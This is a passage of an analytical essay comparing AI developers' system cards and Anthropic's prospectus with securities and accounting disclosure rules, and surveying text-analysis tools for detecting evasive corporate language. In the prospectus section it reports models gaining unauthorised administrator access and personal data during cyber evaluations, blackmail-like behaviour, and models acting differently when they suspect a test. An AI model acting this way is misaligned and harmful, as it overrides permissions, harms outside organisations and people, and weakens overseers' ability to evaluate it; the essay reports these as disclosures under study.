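The Supreme Court decided a related question in April 2024, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie. It held that investors can sue over a half-truth, but not over pure silence, under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. The ruling gives a company with bad news a legal reason to prefer silence to a vague warning, unless another rule requires it to speak. Item 105 requires companies to disclose material risks to investors,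 so complete silence is harder to defend in a prospectus.

The SEC also fined four companies in October 2024 over how they described breaches linked to the hacking of SolarWinds, a software supplier. Unisys had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical although it knew of two, and Check Point had described its known intrusion only in generic terms. In July 2024, a judge had dismissed the SEC's complaint about SolarWinds' own risk factors, and the SEC dropped the rest of that case in November 2025. Companies that describe something that has already happened as only a possibility now probably face a bigger threat from investors' lawsuits than from the SEC.

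When a developer writes in a system card that a model "could" deceive its users or break out of a test environment, readers can ask, as in these cases, whether any of the developer's models has already done so. A developer knows about the incidents its staff have recorded, so immature science is no excuse for leaving the answer out.

### Anthropic's prospectus beside its system cards

Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, is the best available test of whether a frontier developer describes AI risks differently when addressing investors. Few other developers have published a prospectus to compare it with. OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but by September it had ruled out an offering in 2026 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and its risk factors are still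 private.

The length of Anthropic's list of risk factors attracted most of the attention. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. SpaceX owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

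The length of their risk lists doesn't show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than xAI's. Campbell and his colleagues found that riskier companies disclose more, but that was an average across many firms, and SpaceX's list also covers rockets. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly publish sprawling lists (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

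Much of the wording could be any AI company's boilerplate. Anthropic warned that its AI could "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO*, 2026). The warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is startling in a securities filing, but its wording, "could pose", gives no probability. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

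Where both documents cover the same danger, the cards are usually more precise:

| Danger | Prospectus, October 2026 | System cards, September and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | "could result in even greater harm" than AI-assisted cyberattacks | 27 of 32 participants could not have finished in 16 hours without the model; graders put the unaided work at 15 days |
| Models that hide their behaviour | the ability to measure alignment "may decline" | suspicion of a test influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts |
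| AI doing Anthropic's research | models write "a large and growing share" of its code | no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" |

The biology row is the most useful for testing whether vague wording is a sign of ignorance. After more than a year of biological tests, Anthropic's staff knew far more than "even greater harm" conveys. The sentence is vague because a risk factor has to warn investors about a category of loss, and Anthropic's lawyers had no reason to include test scores. Anyone who read only the prospectus and inferred ignorance from its vague wording would have been wrong.

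But the prospectus is more precise about some things that have already gone wrong. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

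Anthropic also wrote that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. These statements use the past tense. Elsewhere in the filing, it warns that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". That sentence alone would have the same defect as Alphabet's, but a reader of the whole filing learns that a smaller version of the danger has already occurred.

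The threat of lawsuits is a plausible reason for this openness. Buyers could later point to an undisclosed break-in in court, but not to a missing probability of extinction. Anthropic may also have wanted to be candid, or may have included the incidents because they were already public. The wording is consistent with all of these explanations.

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is downplaying the danger "quite a lot". He objects that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Mills's description fits when the filing is compared with other prospectuses, but Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own leaders say elsewhere. His comparison is more informative about possible strategic vagueness, because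 the speaker is the same and only the audience differs.

He also points out a difference in what Anthropic says about AI research. As he reads it, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the November card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. The statements are compatible, since one is about a goal and the other about a particular model. Still, Anthropic has a reason to stress progress to investors and distance from the threshold to safety researchers, so the two statements are worth reading together.

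Some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the October filing. Mowshowitz defends the company, saying that the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, too recently for full accounts of the required standard, and that he expected the figures in the next amendment. Securities rules make this kind of omission fairly easy to judge because everyone knows roughly when a company should have its results, but no such timetable exists for a missing safety test.

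The publicly traded companies that own other developers have written much less about the dangers those developers' system cards cover. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet warned that AI products could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", a description that would fit almost any software company. Its subsidiary Google DeepMind now publishes results for named capability levels, including the early warning for cyberattacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro set off. The contrast is partly due to the years between the two documents and partly due to Alphabet's size. A danger that could ruin a company that sells little except AI may be minor for one with Alphabet's advertising income.

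Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the difference between system cards and securities filings may shrink. Rule 10b-5 applies to public statements that investors rely on, whether or not they appear in a formal filing, so shareholders could sue over a misleading sentence in a system card. That gives Anthropic a stronger reason to report known incidents in its cards, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to fill them with standard warnings that judges have tended to accept.

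## Does a duty to grade and estimate losses draw out knowledge? Evidence from contingent liabilities

A listed company's risk factors need not include a likelihood or a cost. But when somebody sues the company, accounting rules require it to grade the likelihood of losing and either estimate the loss or state that it cannot. A pending lawsuit is a contingent liability, a possible loss that depends on an uncertain future event. Once the lawsuit ends, researchers can compare the outcome with what the company wrote.

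### The American procedure

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued its standard on contingent losses in 1975 as FAS 5. Accountants now know it as ASC 450-20. PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* reprints the main passages of the original, which amount to a procedure:

1. Grade the likelihood of a loss. "Probable" means likely to occur, "remote" means that the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" covers everything in between.
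2. If the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, book it, which means subtracting it from profit before any court has ruled.
3. If the loss is only reasonably possible, or is probable but too uncertain to estimate, describe it in the notes to the accounts. Give an estimate or a range there, "or state that such an estimate cannot be made".
4. If the loss is remote, the company can usually leave it out.

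In the standard's example, a company in a tax dispute expects to owe $2 million, and a second issue in the case could cost it another $8 million. The company books the $2 million. If losing on the second issue is reasonably possible, it also discloses the potential $8 million loss.

When the company has only a range, it books the best estimate within it, or the lowest figure if no estimate is better than another. PwC's *US GAAP* adds that an offer to settle generally sets the minimum probable loss. A company that has offered $15 million will therefore struggle to claim that it cannot estimate its loss.

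The procedure has two weak points. First, the grades have no numbers attached, as Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* points out, so companies have to use judgement. Second, if nobody has made a claim and no potential claimant seems to know about the problem, the company can stay silent unless it thinks a claim is probable and a bad outcome at least reasonably possible. The duty is therefore weakest when only the company knows that something is wrong.

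### The international standard and its exemption

Companies in many other countries follow the IFRS Foundation's IAS 37, which defines "probable" as more likely than not. A company that puts its chance of losing at 55% must book the loss under IAS 37, but under the American standard it could argue that 55% is not yet "likely".

| | ASC 450-20 | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "probable" | Likely, with no number | Above 50% |
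| Amount to book if any figure from $10m to $50m is equally likely | $10m | $30m |
| Having no estimate | The company must state this | For a probable loss, acceptable only in "extremely rare" cases; for other losses, the company must state that an estimate is not practicable |
| Information that would seriously harm the company in a dispute | No general exemption | The company may withhold it in "extremely rare" cases, but must state that it has done so and why |

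The last row matters most for AI. Under paragraph 92 of IAS 37, a company that withholds such information must still describe the general nature of the dispute. Readers then know that the company is withholding something, whereas in economists' models of silence they cannot tell withholding from ignorance. California's SB 53 has a similar rule for AI developers that redact their safety documents.

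A company can satisfy much of this duty with boilerplate. voestalpine, an Austrian steel company, wrote that it was "invoking the safeguard clause in accordance with IAS 37.92" because disclosure could seriously harm its interests. Readers learn that the company withheld something, but the reason it gave only restates the legal test for withholding, and any company with a lawsuit could copy it. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is now revising IAS 37, but its *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026) lists no change to the exemption.

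### What companies wrote before they lost

Investors have long complained that companies overuse the sentence "an estimate cannot be made". In a 2007 survey reported by CFA Institute (2008), which represents investment professionals, members rated disclosures about lawsuits 4.0 out of 5 for importance and 3.1 for quality. The institute also wrote that companies given the option to disclose an amount usually choose not to.

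Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer (2010) studied lawsuits that turned out to be material, working back from when each one ended. They found that companies did not always mention the lawsuit, even in the reporting period just before it ended, according to *The scale and scope of corporate litigation exposure* (Billings, Petrovits and Wang, 2021).

Hennes (2014), in *Disclosure of contingent legal liabilities*, studied employment discrimination cases and found that companies rarely gave a figure for the expected loss. Companies that said they could not estimate the loss were more likely to lose, and they lost more. This wording therefore helped investors judge the danger, but it doesn't show that these companies were hiding an estimate, because a large, complicated case is also harder to estimate honestly.

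Billings and her colleagues started from court records, which include the lawsuits that studies of company reports miss because no company mentioned them. Excluding financial firms, shareholder suits and product liability cases over personal injury, they found 75,421 suits filed in federal courts against 3,230 public companies from 2006 to 2016. Some suits named several companies, so there were 90,255 suit-company pairs. The companies disclosed only 3% of these in their reports, and 7.2% of those that they went on to lose in court.

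Much of this silence was probably legitimate, because most of the suits may have been too small or too weak to matter. Judging from the figures, companies lost about 6.7% of the cases they disclosed and 2.7% of those they did not, against 2.8% overall. Disclosure therefore signalled a higher risk of defeat, but undisclosed cases were only slightly safer than average. These rates count only defeats in court. Another 38% of cases were settled, mostly for undisclosed sums.

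Companies made 60% of their disclosures within 90 days of the suit being filed. If they had been reporting what they learned as cases unfolded, more should have come later. Companies were also more likely to disclose when investors could learn of the suit elsewhere, such as from the news or another defendant. Companies with heavy debts were less likely to disclose, particularly in cases they went on to lose, and Billings and colleagues suspect that some of them were hiding lawsuits to seem less risky to lenders.

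Tax disputes allow a stricter test, because the tax authority's files record what it demanded from the company. Gleason and Mills (2002), in *Materiality and Contingent Tax Liability Reporting*, used confidential audit data on 100 large industrial firms from 1987 to 1995. The firms often failed to disclose claims worth more than 5% of their income, a common rule of thumb for what matters to investors. However, *Reporting and Recording of Contingent Tax Liabilities* (2020), which also used confidential audit data from large firms, found that disclosure was related to the size of the claim and to the final settlement, even though the notes contained little detail.

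*The Impact of Recognition Versus Disclosure on Financial Information* (Clor-Proell and Maines, 2014) reports an experiment in which financial managers estimated a contingent liability. Managers from public companies gave lower figures when the amount would appear only in the notes than when the company would book it. Managers from private companies, who face less pressure from investors, gave similar figures in both cases. This is fairly direct evidence of strategic bias, since only the placement differed.

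It also seems to conflict with the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to conclude that models were below a threshold. Both could be right. Booking a loss lowers reported profit, which companies can bear, and auditors check the figure. A long pause would have hurt Anthropic far more, and no auditor checked its decisions.

### When "we cannot estimate" is true

In some cases a company could not have known how likely or how large a loss would be. The insurance broker Marsh & McLennan paid $850 million in a settlement after an investigation by New York's attorney general, and shareholders then sued it for not having set money aside earlier. According to SIFMA (2008), a securities industry trade group, the judge found that on the facts alleged the company could not have assessed either before settlement talks began.

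SIFMA also cites a case that supports the critics. Shareholders sued the technology company SeaChange for writing that it could not be certain how a patent suit would end, when it allegedly knew that it would probably lose. If the allegation was true, the statement was a clear case of strategic vagueness. The court dismissed the claim because the company "was not obligated to predict the outcome".

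Ignorance can also result from how a company passes information around. The SEC fined General Motors $1 million in January 2017 over its handling of a defective ignition switch. Some staff had understood by spring 2012 that there was a safety problem, but the accountants responsible for grading the loss did not hear of the internal investigation until November 2013, so they had no reason to grade it for about 18 months. A system card can have the same problem if the staff who write it never hear what the engineers have seen.

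### Questions from the regulator

The SEC's staff began to press companies on this point in 2010. They review company filings and can send a comment letter asking a company to explain or improve what it wrote. According to the transcript from Willkie (2011), the chief accountant of the division that sends these letters told a panel in January 2011 that the staff had begun to re-emphasise loss contingencies in April 2010.

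The staff used two tests that a reader of system cards could borrow. The first is how long a case has been open. EisnerAmper's *Disclosure of Possible Losses* (2011) reports the staff's view that a company may reasonably have no estimate early in a case, but that the longer the case stays open, the more likely it is that the company can give at least a range. The second test applied when a large settlement appeared. According to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *NYC Bar Program Litigation Contingency Reporting*, the staff then reread the company's earlier filings and asked when it had first booked a loss and what event had triggered this. They did not accept a smooth build-up of, say, $25 million a quarter towards a $200 million settlement, because a company is supposed to book a loss when it learns something new about the case.

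Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* notes that the staff also often challenge companies that leave out a range on the grounds that their estimates lack "precision and confidence". AI developers could easily make the same excuse, but it is a poor one because the purpose of a range is to express a lack of precision.

Billings and colleagues found that a company was more likely to disclose a new lawsuit if the SEC had recently sent it a letter about its earlier disclosures. But the overall rate of disclosure fell after 2011, particularly for cases that companies lost, and the SEC later sent fewer letters on the subject. In most of its letters, the SEC had asked companies to improve what they had already disclosed, and it had rarely asked about lawsuits they had not mentioned.

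### Why the FASB's reforms failed

The FASB tried twice to make companies give more detail. Its 2008 draft would have stopped companies from simply saying that an estimate "cannot be made". A company would have had to publish the amount claimed against it or, if no amount was claimed, its best estimate of the most it could lose. It would also have had to give its view of the most likely outcome. The 2010 draft was milder, but it seemed to require companies to publish the amounts they had booked. Above the Law's *Inside Straight* (2011) describes how company officers understood this: "You must tell the plaintiffs how much you anticipate losing in their lawsuits."

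Critics had reason to fear that publishing loss estimates would hurt shareholders, the people the rule exists to help. Suppose a company's lawyers expect it to lose $60 million at trial, while the plaintiff, who has seen less of the evidence, would settle for $25 million. Once the company publishes its estimate, the plaintiff has no reason to accept less than about $60 million, and the company's shareholders pay the extra $35 million. Cooley's *FASB Cancels Topic 450, Loss Contingency Project* gives this kind of case, where the other side has underestimated its claim, as an example of the harm critics feared.

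SIFMA's letter, written on behalf of the chief lawyers of 20 financial firms, expanded on the objection. A published estimate could become a floor for settlement demands, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read it to the jury. Plaintiffs would have no matching duty, since they often do not have to name a sum and some states forbid them to. Auditors would want to see the legal reasoning behind each estimate, and a company that shared it might lose the right to withhold it from its opponents. A company under investigation might incriminate itself by predicting a penalty. Goodwin's *Proposed FAS 5 Amendment Poses Heightened Risks* (2008) warned that even if a company combined several lawsuits into one figure, opponents might "reverse engineer" the amount for each.

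SIFMA also argued that the estimates would be worthless because they would match the real results only by chance. This weakens the first argument, since a plaintiff learns little from a worthless guess, but doesn't refute it, because even a bad guess could sway a jury or show how much the company was prepared to pay.

The 2008 draft would have required companies to disclose some remote losses that could be severe. An experiment by Fanning and colleagues (2015) later gave another reason to object, finding that adding low-probability risks to a disclosure can make some investors think the overall risk is lower, even though each addition can only increase it. System cards that list many improbable dangers beside one serious one might have the same effect.

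Investors who wrote to the FASB generally supported the 2008 draft, but companies and lawyers far outnumbered them. According to Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda*, the two drafts drew more than 240 and 350 letters, most of them hostile, and the board voted 5–2 in July 2012 to drop the project. The majority thought that the existing rules were adequate and that the SEC's scrutiny had improved compliance. Billings and her colleagues later collected data that give little support to the majority's optimism about how often companies disclose, although the quality of the disclosures may have improved.

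The objection that disclosure helps a company's opponents in court is strong when the company would have to publish a figure for a single case, but much weaker when it would only have to explain why it has no figure. CFA Institute had suggested that a company unable to estimate its loss should give its reasons, along with facts already in the court papers, such as the damages sought and its defence. The 2010 draft would have required companies to give reasons, according to Mondaq's *FASB Proposes Changes to Loss Contingencies Disclosure Requirements*, but the FASB abandoned this requirement with the rest of the draft.

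For an AI developer, the opponent is usually an attacker rather than a plaintiff. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that there is a 15% chance that a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory, but could gain a lot from learning which step the model makes easier. A developer can therefore publish a probability more safely than a defendant can, though it might still worry that a future plaintiff would quote the number in court.

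### What readers take "probable" to mean

Grades help only if the writer and the reader understand them the same way. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

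Doupnik and Richter (2003) found that American and German-speaking accountants also attached different probabilities to some of the same expressions in accounting standards. In experiments set in an accounting context, Piercey (2009) found that people with a reason to prefer one conclusion were more biased when they stated the probability in words than when they had to give a number.

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people what probabilities sentences from one of these reports conveyed. Their answers were too close to 50%, even when they had the panel's definitions in front of them. Answers were more accurate when the numerical range appeared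 next to the word in the sentence. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. The numbers reduced readers' errors but did not eliminate them.

A developer that wrote "very unlikely (less than 10%)" would therefore be clearer than Anthropic's August Risk Report, which used "very unlikely" without a number. But the panel's scale is too coarse for catastrophes. If each of 12 releases carried an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 72%, whereas if each carried a one in 1,000 chance, it would be 1.2%. The panel's scale labels both per-release chances "very unlikely", so developers would need several more grades below 1%.

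The panel also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. It could be useful for developers to do the same, because a 10% estimate based on three large trials calls for a different response than a 10% estimate based on a single short discussion.

### Rewriting a rule-out statement

Suppose a developer has written, "We cannot rule out that our models substantially help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons." The Active Site trial's pooled estimate for mid-2025 models, a 1.42-fold increase in success with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, is enough for a more informative version. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is

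(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.32

A doubling of success lies (ln 2 − ln 1.42) ÷ 0.32 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above the best estimate, which leaves a probability of about 14% that the true effect is at least that large. A tripling lies about 2.3 standard deviations above it, which leaves about 1%. The developer could then write:

> We think it unlikely (about 14%) that our mid-2025 models at least double a novice's success at the laboratory tasks tested, and very unlikely (about 1%) that they triple it. Our best estimate is 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6. We have low confidence in these estimates because they rest on one eight-week trial with 153 people. We have no estimate for trained biologists because we have not run or scheduled a trial with them. We have withheld the results for one task because they would show an attacker where the models help most, but a government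 institute has seen those results. We would strengthen our safeguards if a second trial put the best estimate above 2.

The statistics come from the trial, but the rest of the statement is invented. It is much longer than the original, and each addition gives an outsider something to check. The sentence about trained biologists shows where the developer may have avoided learning something, since readers can ask why it has not scheduled a trial. If next year's card contains the same sentence, the SEC staff's test of age applies. The sentence about withheld results follows paragraph 92 of IAS 37 but adds an outside reader. Without that reader, it could become as empty as voestalpine's. The final sentence commits the developer to a number before the next result arrives.

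The developer could still abuse this format by choosing a flattering trial or reporting a range so wide that no result would contradict it. The figures of 14% and 1% also cover only the uncertainty within the trial. They would be too low for a newer model, or if participants had used the AI badly, so an honest developer would have to use judgement to widen the range.

### Where the comparison fails

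A lawyer who estimates the cost of a discrimination suit can look at thousands of earlier ones. SIFMA argued that even these are too varied to support a prediction, and AI developers have far less evidence. Nobody has a record of how often models with a given test score have helped someone make a weapon. A developer's probability for such an event will rest mostly on judgement, and stating it precisely could make it seem better founded than it is.

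Lawsuits also end, whereas a developer's statement about catastrophic risk may never be tested by events. The SEC's staff could question an old "cannot be estimated" because a settlement later revealed the cost. Developers could partly make up for this by grading claims that can soon be checked, such as whether an outside tester will get past a safeguard within three months. Suppose a developer gave each of 40 such claims a 10% chance of coming true, and nine did. If the grades were right and the claims independent, nine or more would come true only about 1.5% of the time, so readers would have good reason to distrust the developer's other grades. Accurate grades on small questions would be weaker evidence about large ones, because a developer could be careful with the claims that outsiders can check and evasive about the rest.

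A company's loss in court also depends little on what it wrote in the notes to its accounts. But an AI developer that reports a 14% chance that its model would give novices serious help with an attack will probably strengthen its safeguards, and governments may act too. If no attack follows, the estimate may have been too high, or these measures may have prevented one.

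## Can text analysis detect evasion?

Few AI developers give probabilities or ranges for their claims, so readers mostly have to judge ordinary prose. Accounting and finance researchers have been writing software to judge companies' prose for well over a decade. Much of it analyses earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers present results and take questions from financial analysts. These calls are useful to study because managers have to answer specific questions on the spot, and later events, such as a correction to the accounts, sometimes reveal that something was wrong.

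### Counting uncertain words

The simplest method is to count how many words in a document appear on a chosen list and divide by the total number of words. Researchers used to take their lists from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, until Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, found that almost three quarters of the words it treated as negative, such as "tax" and "liability", usually have no negative meaning in a financial report. They wrote their own lists, including one for uncertainty ("approximate", "depend") and one for weak commitment ("could", "might").

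OpenAI's statement "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" scores zero because none of its seven words is on either list. METR's "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" is also seven words long but scores higher, because at least "uncertain" counts. By this measure, OpenAI, which has a model to launch, sounds more certain than METR, an independent tester.

Adding "cannot rule out" to the list would fix that example, but the score still wouldn't distinguish honest hedges from strategic ones. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined online tools that tell companies whether they comply with the EU's AI law, and found hedging in 65% of the sentences in the tools' reports. The researchers accept that some of this hedging is appropriate, since compliance can depend on facts the tool doesn't have.

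Grammar may reveal a little more. Mowshowitz complained about the passive voice in Anthropic's prospectus, and *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) gives some support to readers who distrust it. In calls from 2008 to 2024, passive wording at companies with disappointing earnings had no effect on the share price on the day of the announcement, but it predicted lower returns over the next 61 trading days. Investors seem to have missed something in the wording. However, an average over many calls is weak evidence about whether any one passive sentence hides something.

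### Measuring readability

Another approach is to measure how hard a text is to read. The most common measure is the Gunning Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A score of 16 on the Fog readability index means that a reader needs roughly 16 years of education. In 2008, Feng Li found that companies with lower profits wrote less readable annual reports, and many researchers came to treat complex language as a sign that managers were hiding something.

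But complex language can also be informative. The vague statement about help to novices in the previous section scores about 16, and so does the first sentence of its much more precise rewrite, which gives two probabilities. The precise sentence is longer but has fewer long words, so the two effects cancel out.

*Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) found the same ambiguity in real reports. It sorted companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price reacted. Reports were most complex when the news was very good or very bad, although the average Fog scores differed by only about 0.2 points. The paper explains this with a model in which only some investors are experts. A manager with excellent news adds technical detail because the experts will understand it and raise their estimates. A manager with terrible news adds irrelevant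 detail to blunt the reaction, while one with middling news writes simply to avoid being mistaken for a manager with terrible news.

### Separating information from obfuscation

In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) argue that complex language contains both information, which helps investors understand the company, and obfuscation, which makes the company harder to understand. They tried to separate the two. A study that measures only total complexity combines their opposing effects.

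They analysed 60,172 earnings calls from 2002 to 2011 and used the analysts as a benchmark. Analysts discussing a drug company need technical terms as much as its managers do, but they have little reason to be obscure, because they are trying to get information out. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the Fog index separately for the managers and the analysts on each call.
2. Use the analysts' score, along with measures of how complicated the business is, to predict how complex the managers' language should be. This predicted part is the information component.
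3. Subtract the prediction from the managers' actual score. The remainder is the obfuscation component.

Suppose the managers of two companies both score 18 for the complexity of their language. At the first company, the business is complicated and the analysts also use complex language, so the predicted score is 18 and the remainder is zero. At the second, the predicted score is 14, which leaves 4 points of complexity that neither the business nor the analysts' questions explain.

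Bushee and his colleagues had no record of what managers intended, so they tested the split against information asymmetry, the gap between what different investors know. When this gap is wide, people are wary of trading against someone better informed, and each trade moves the price more. A standard measure of this effect divides the size of the day's price change by the value of the shares traded. By this measure, a share that moves 1% on $1 million of trading is ten times less liquid than one that moves 1% on $10 million.

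Bushee and colleagues found that the information component went with a narrower gap and the obfuscation component with a wider one, as expected if the split works. Arnold (2018), summarizing the paper for investment professionals, puts the liquidity loss from obfuscation at up to 12% at median values. He also notes that complex language from poorly performing companies was partly informative, so a reader who dismissed all of it as spin would have missed information.

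This is probably the best method for the problem of vague disclosures, because it estimates how complex an honest speaker's language would have been. But the validation shows only that the complexity beyond that estimate was unhelpful. A manager who did not understand the company's problems might also ramble and leave investors just as poorly informed. Some of the excess complexity can also come from difficulty with English. *Causes and consequences of linguistic complexity in non-U.S. firm conference calls* (Brochet, Naranjo and Yu, 2012) found that managers' language was more complex where the language barrier was greater, and that the market reacted less to it.

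The American Accounting Association (2017) describes an experiment in which Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp gave 203 people company disclosures that were easy or hard to read. Those with the hard version relied more on outside information, which partly defeats the purpose of obfuscation, while those with the easy version may have relied too much on the company. However, Chicago Booth reports that Suslava found euphemisms on earnings calls significantly delayed investors' negative reactions.

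### Classifying deception

In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), Larcker and Zakolyukina looked for outright deception. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to the accounts discussed on it. They trained statistical models on nearly 30,000 calls, using types of words that psychologists had linked to lying.

The models did 6% to 16% better than random guessing on calls they had not seen. Deceptive executives referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", and less often to shareholder value. Deceptive chief executives also used more extreme positive words, such as "fantastic", and fewer words expressing anxiety.

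That result is real but too weak to support an accusation against any one executive. The labels are also imperfect, because a correction shows that the accounts were wrong, but the speaker may not have known it. Strategic vagueness also usually involves no lie. If a developer writes "we cannot rule out" a danger it has already confirmed, the statement is misleading but literally true, and a classifier trained on false accounts may not detect it.

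### Detecting non-answers

Evasion is easier to define when someone has asked a question. *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2021) searched managers' replies for phrases that signal a non-answer. It distinguished between managers refusing to answer, saying they were unable to, and promising to follow up after the call. Refusal roughly matches withholding, and inability roughly matches ignorance, but the software records only which one a manager claimed, not whether the claim was true.

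Managers gave non-answers to about 11% of questions. They were less forthcoming when competition was intense, especially about products, and more forthcoming before raising money. Ignorance alone probably doesn't explain this pattern, because managers are unlikely to become better informed just before they need investors. Researchers can therefore find evidence of strategy across many companies without being able to identify which non-answers were strategic.

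Other software compares the topic of an answer with the topic of the question. *Unraveling Managerial Tangents in Firm Disclosure* (2023) assumes that a large mismatch shows a deliberate change of subject. Some mismatches are surely deliberate, but managers also misunderstand questions, or talk about a related topic because it is all they know about.

The largest attempt so far to train and test such detectors is *EvasionBench* (2026), by Ma, Lin and Yang. They started with 22.7 million question-and-answer pairs from earnings calls between 2002 and 2022. After filtering, they built a training set of 84,000 pairs and a test set of 1,000 that a person had labelled. Each answer had one of three labels:

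- direct, if it fully addressed the question;
- intermediate, if it gave related context but sidestepped what the analyst had asked;
- fully evasive, if it ignored the question, refused to answer or went off topic.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash independently labelled each pair in the training set. When their labels differed, both models and GPT-5.2 voted on which was better. Votes varied widely between judges. On the 3,645 disputed answers, Opus chose "direct" for 53%, while GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" for 57%.

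To check the human labels, a second person labelled 100 of the test pairs and agreed with the first on 89. With three equally common labels, two people guessing at random would agree on about a third. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.89 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.835

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this is a high score. But 10 of the 11 disagreements involved the "intermediate" label, which also covers the partial answers common in system cards. In an earlier trial with five labels instead of three, agreement was below 0.5.

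The best detector, a small model that Ma and colleagues trained for the task, gave the right label 84.8% of the time. The best large general-purpose models then available did about as well or slightly worse, but others did much worse, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was right only 66.7% of the time. More than half of the small model's mistakes were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, often because they included a hedge. For example, when an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, the manager replied, "We do expect it to occur soon". People counted this as a direct answer, but the detector did not.

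EvasionBench measures whether a manager answered the question, regardless of the reason for not answering. A refusal such as "we don't provide that granularity" counts as fully evasive even if the details would help a competitor. A developer that declined to name the laboratory step its model makes easier would get the same label, even though it may be right to withhold that detail.

### Listening to the call

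In *Lie to Me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether managers' voices reveal more than their words. They collected 1,039 earnings calls from 548 companies. After 212 of the calls, the company told the regulator within two years that it would file a financial report late. Late filings often point to trouble with the accounts, so Chen and Zhang used them as a rough sign that managers had been evasive.

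For the text, the language model Kimi K2.6 read up to eight exchanges from each call and answered 45 yes-or-no questions about each exchange, such as whether the manager gave a number, refused to answer or hedged. For the audio, a small program learned to predict late filings from the internal readings of Moshi, a model trained on spoken conversation. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random call that preceded a late filing above a random call that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

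| What the method used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.55 |
| Length of the call only | 0.71 |
| Audio only (average of three runs) | 0.85 |
| Text and audio (average of three runs) | 0.89 |

The text judge did barely better than chance and much worse than a stopwatch, which is discouraging for readers of system cards, who have only text. The result shows that this checklist, applied to this text, predicts late filings poorly. It does not show that the judge failed to recognise evasion, because nobody labelled the answers as evasive or direct. A company can file late because of an auditor dispute that began a year after a call in which the manager had nothing to evade. The judge also saw at most eight exchanges, taken from automatic captions.

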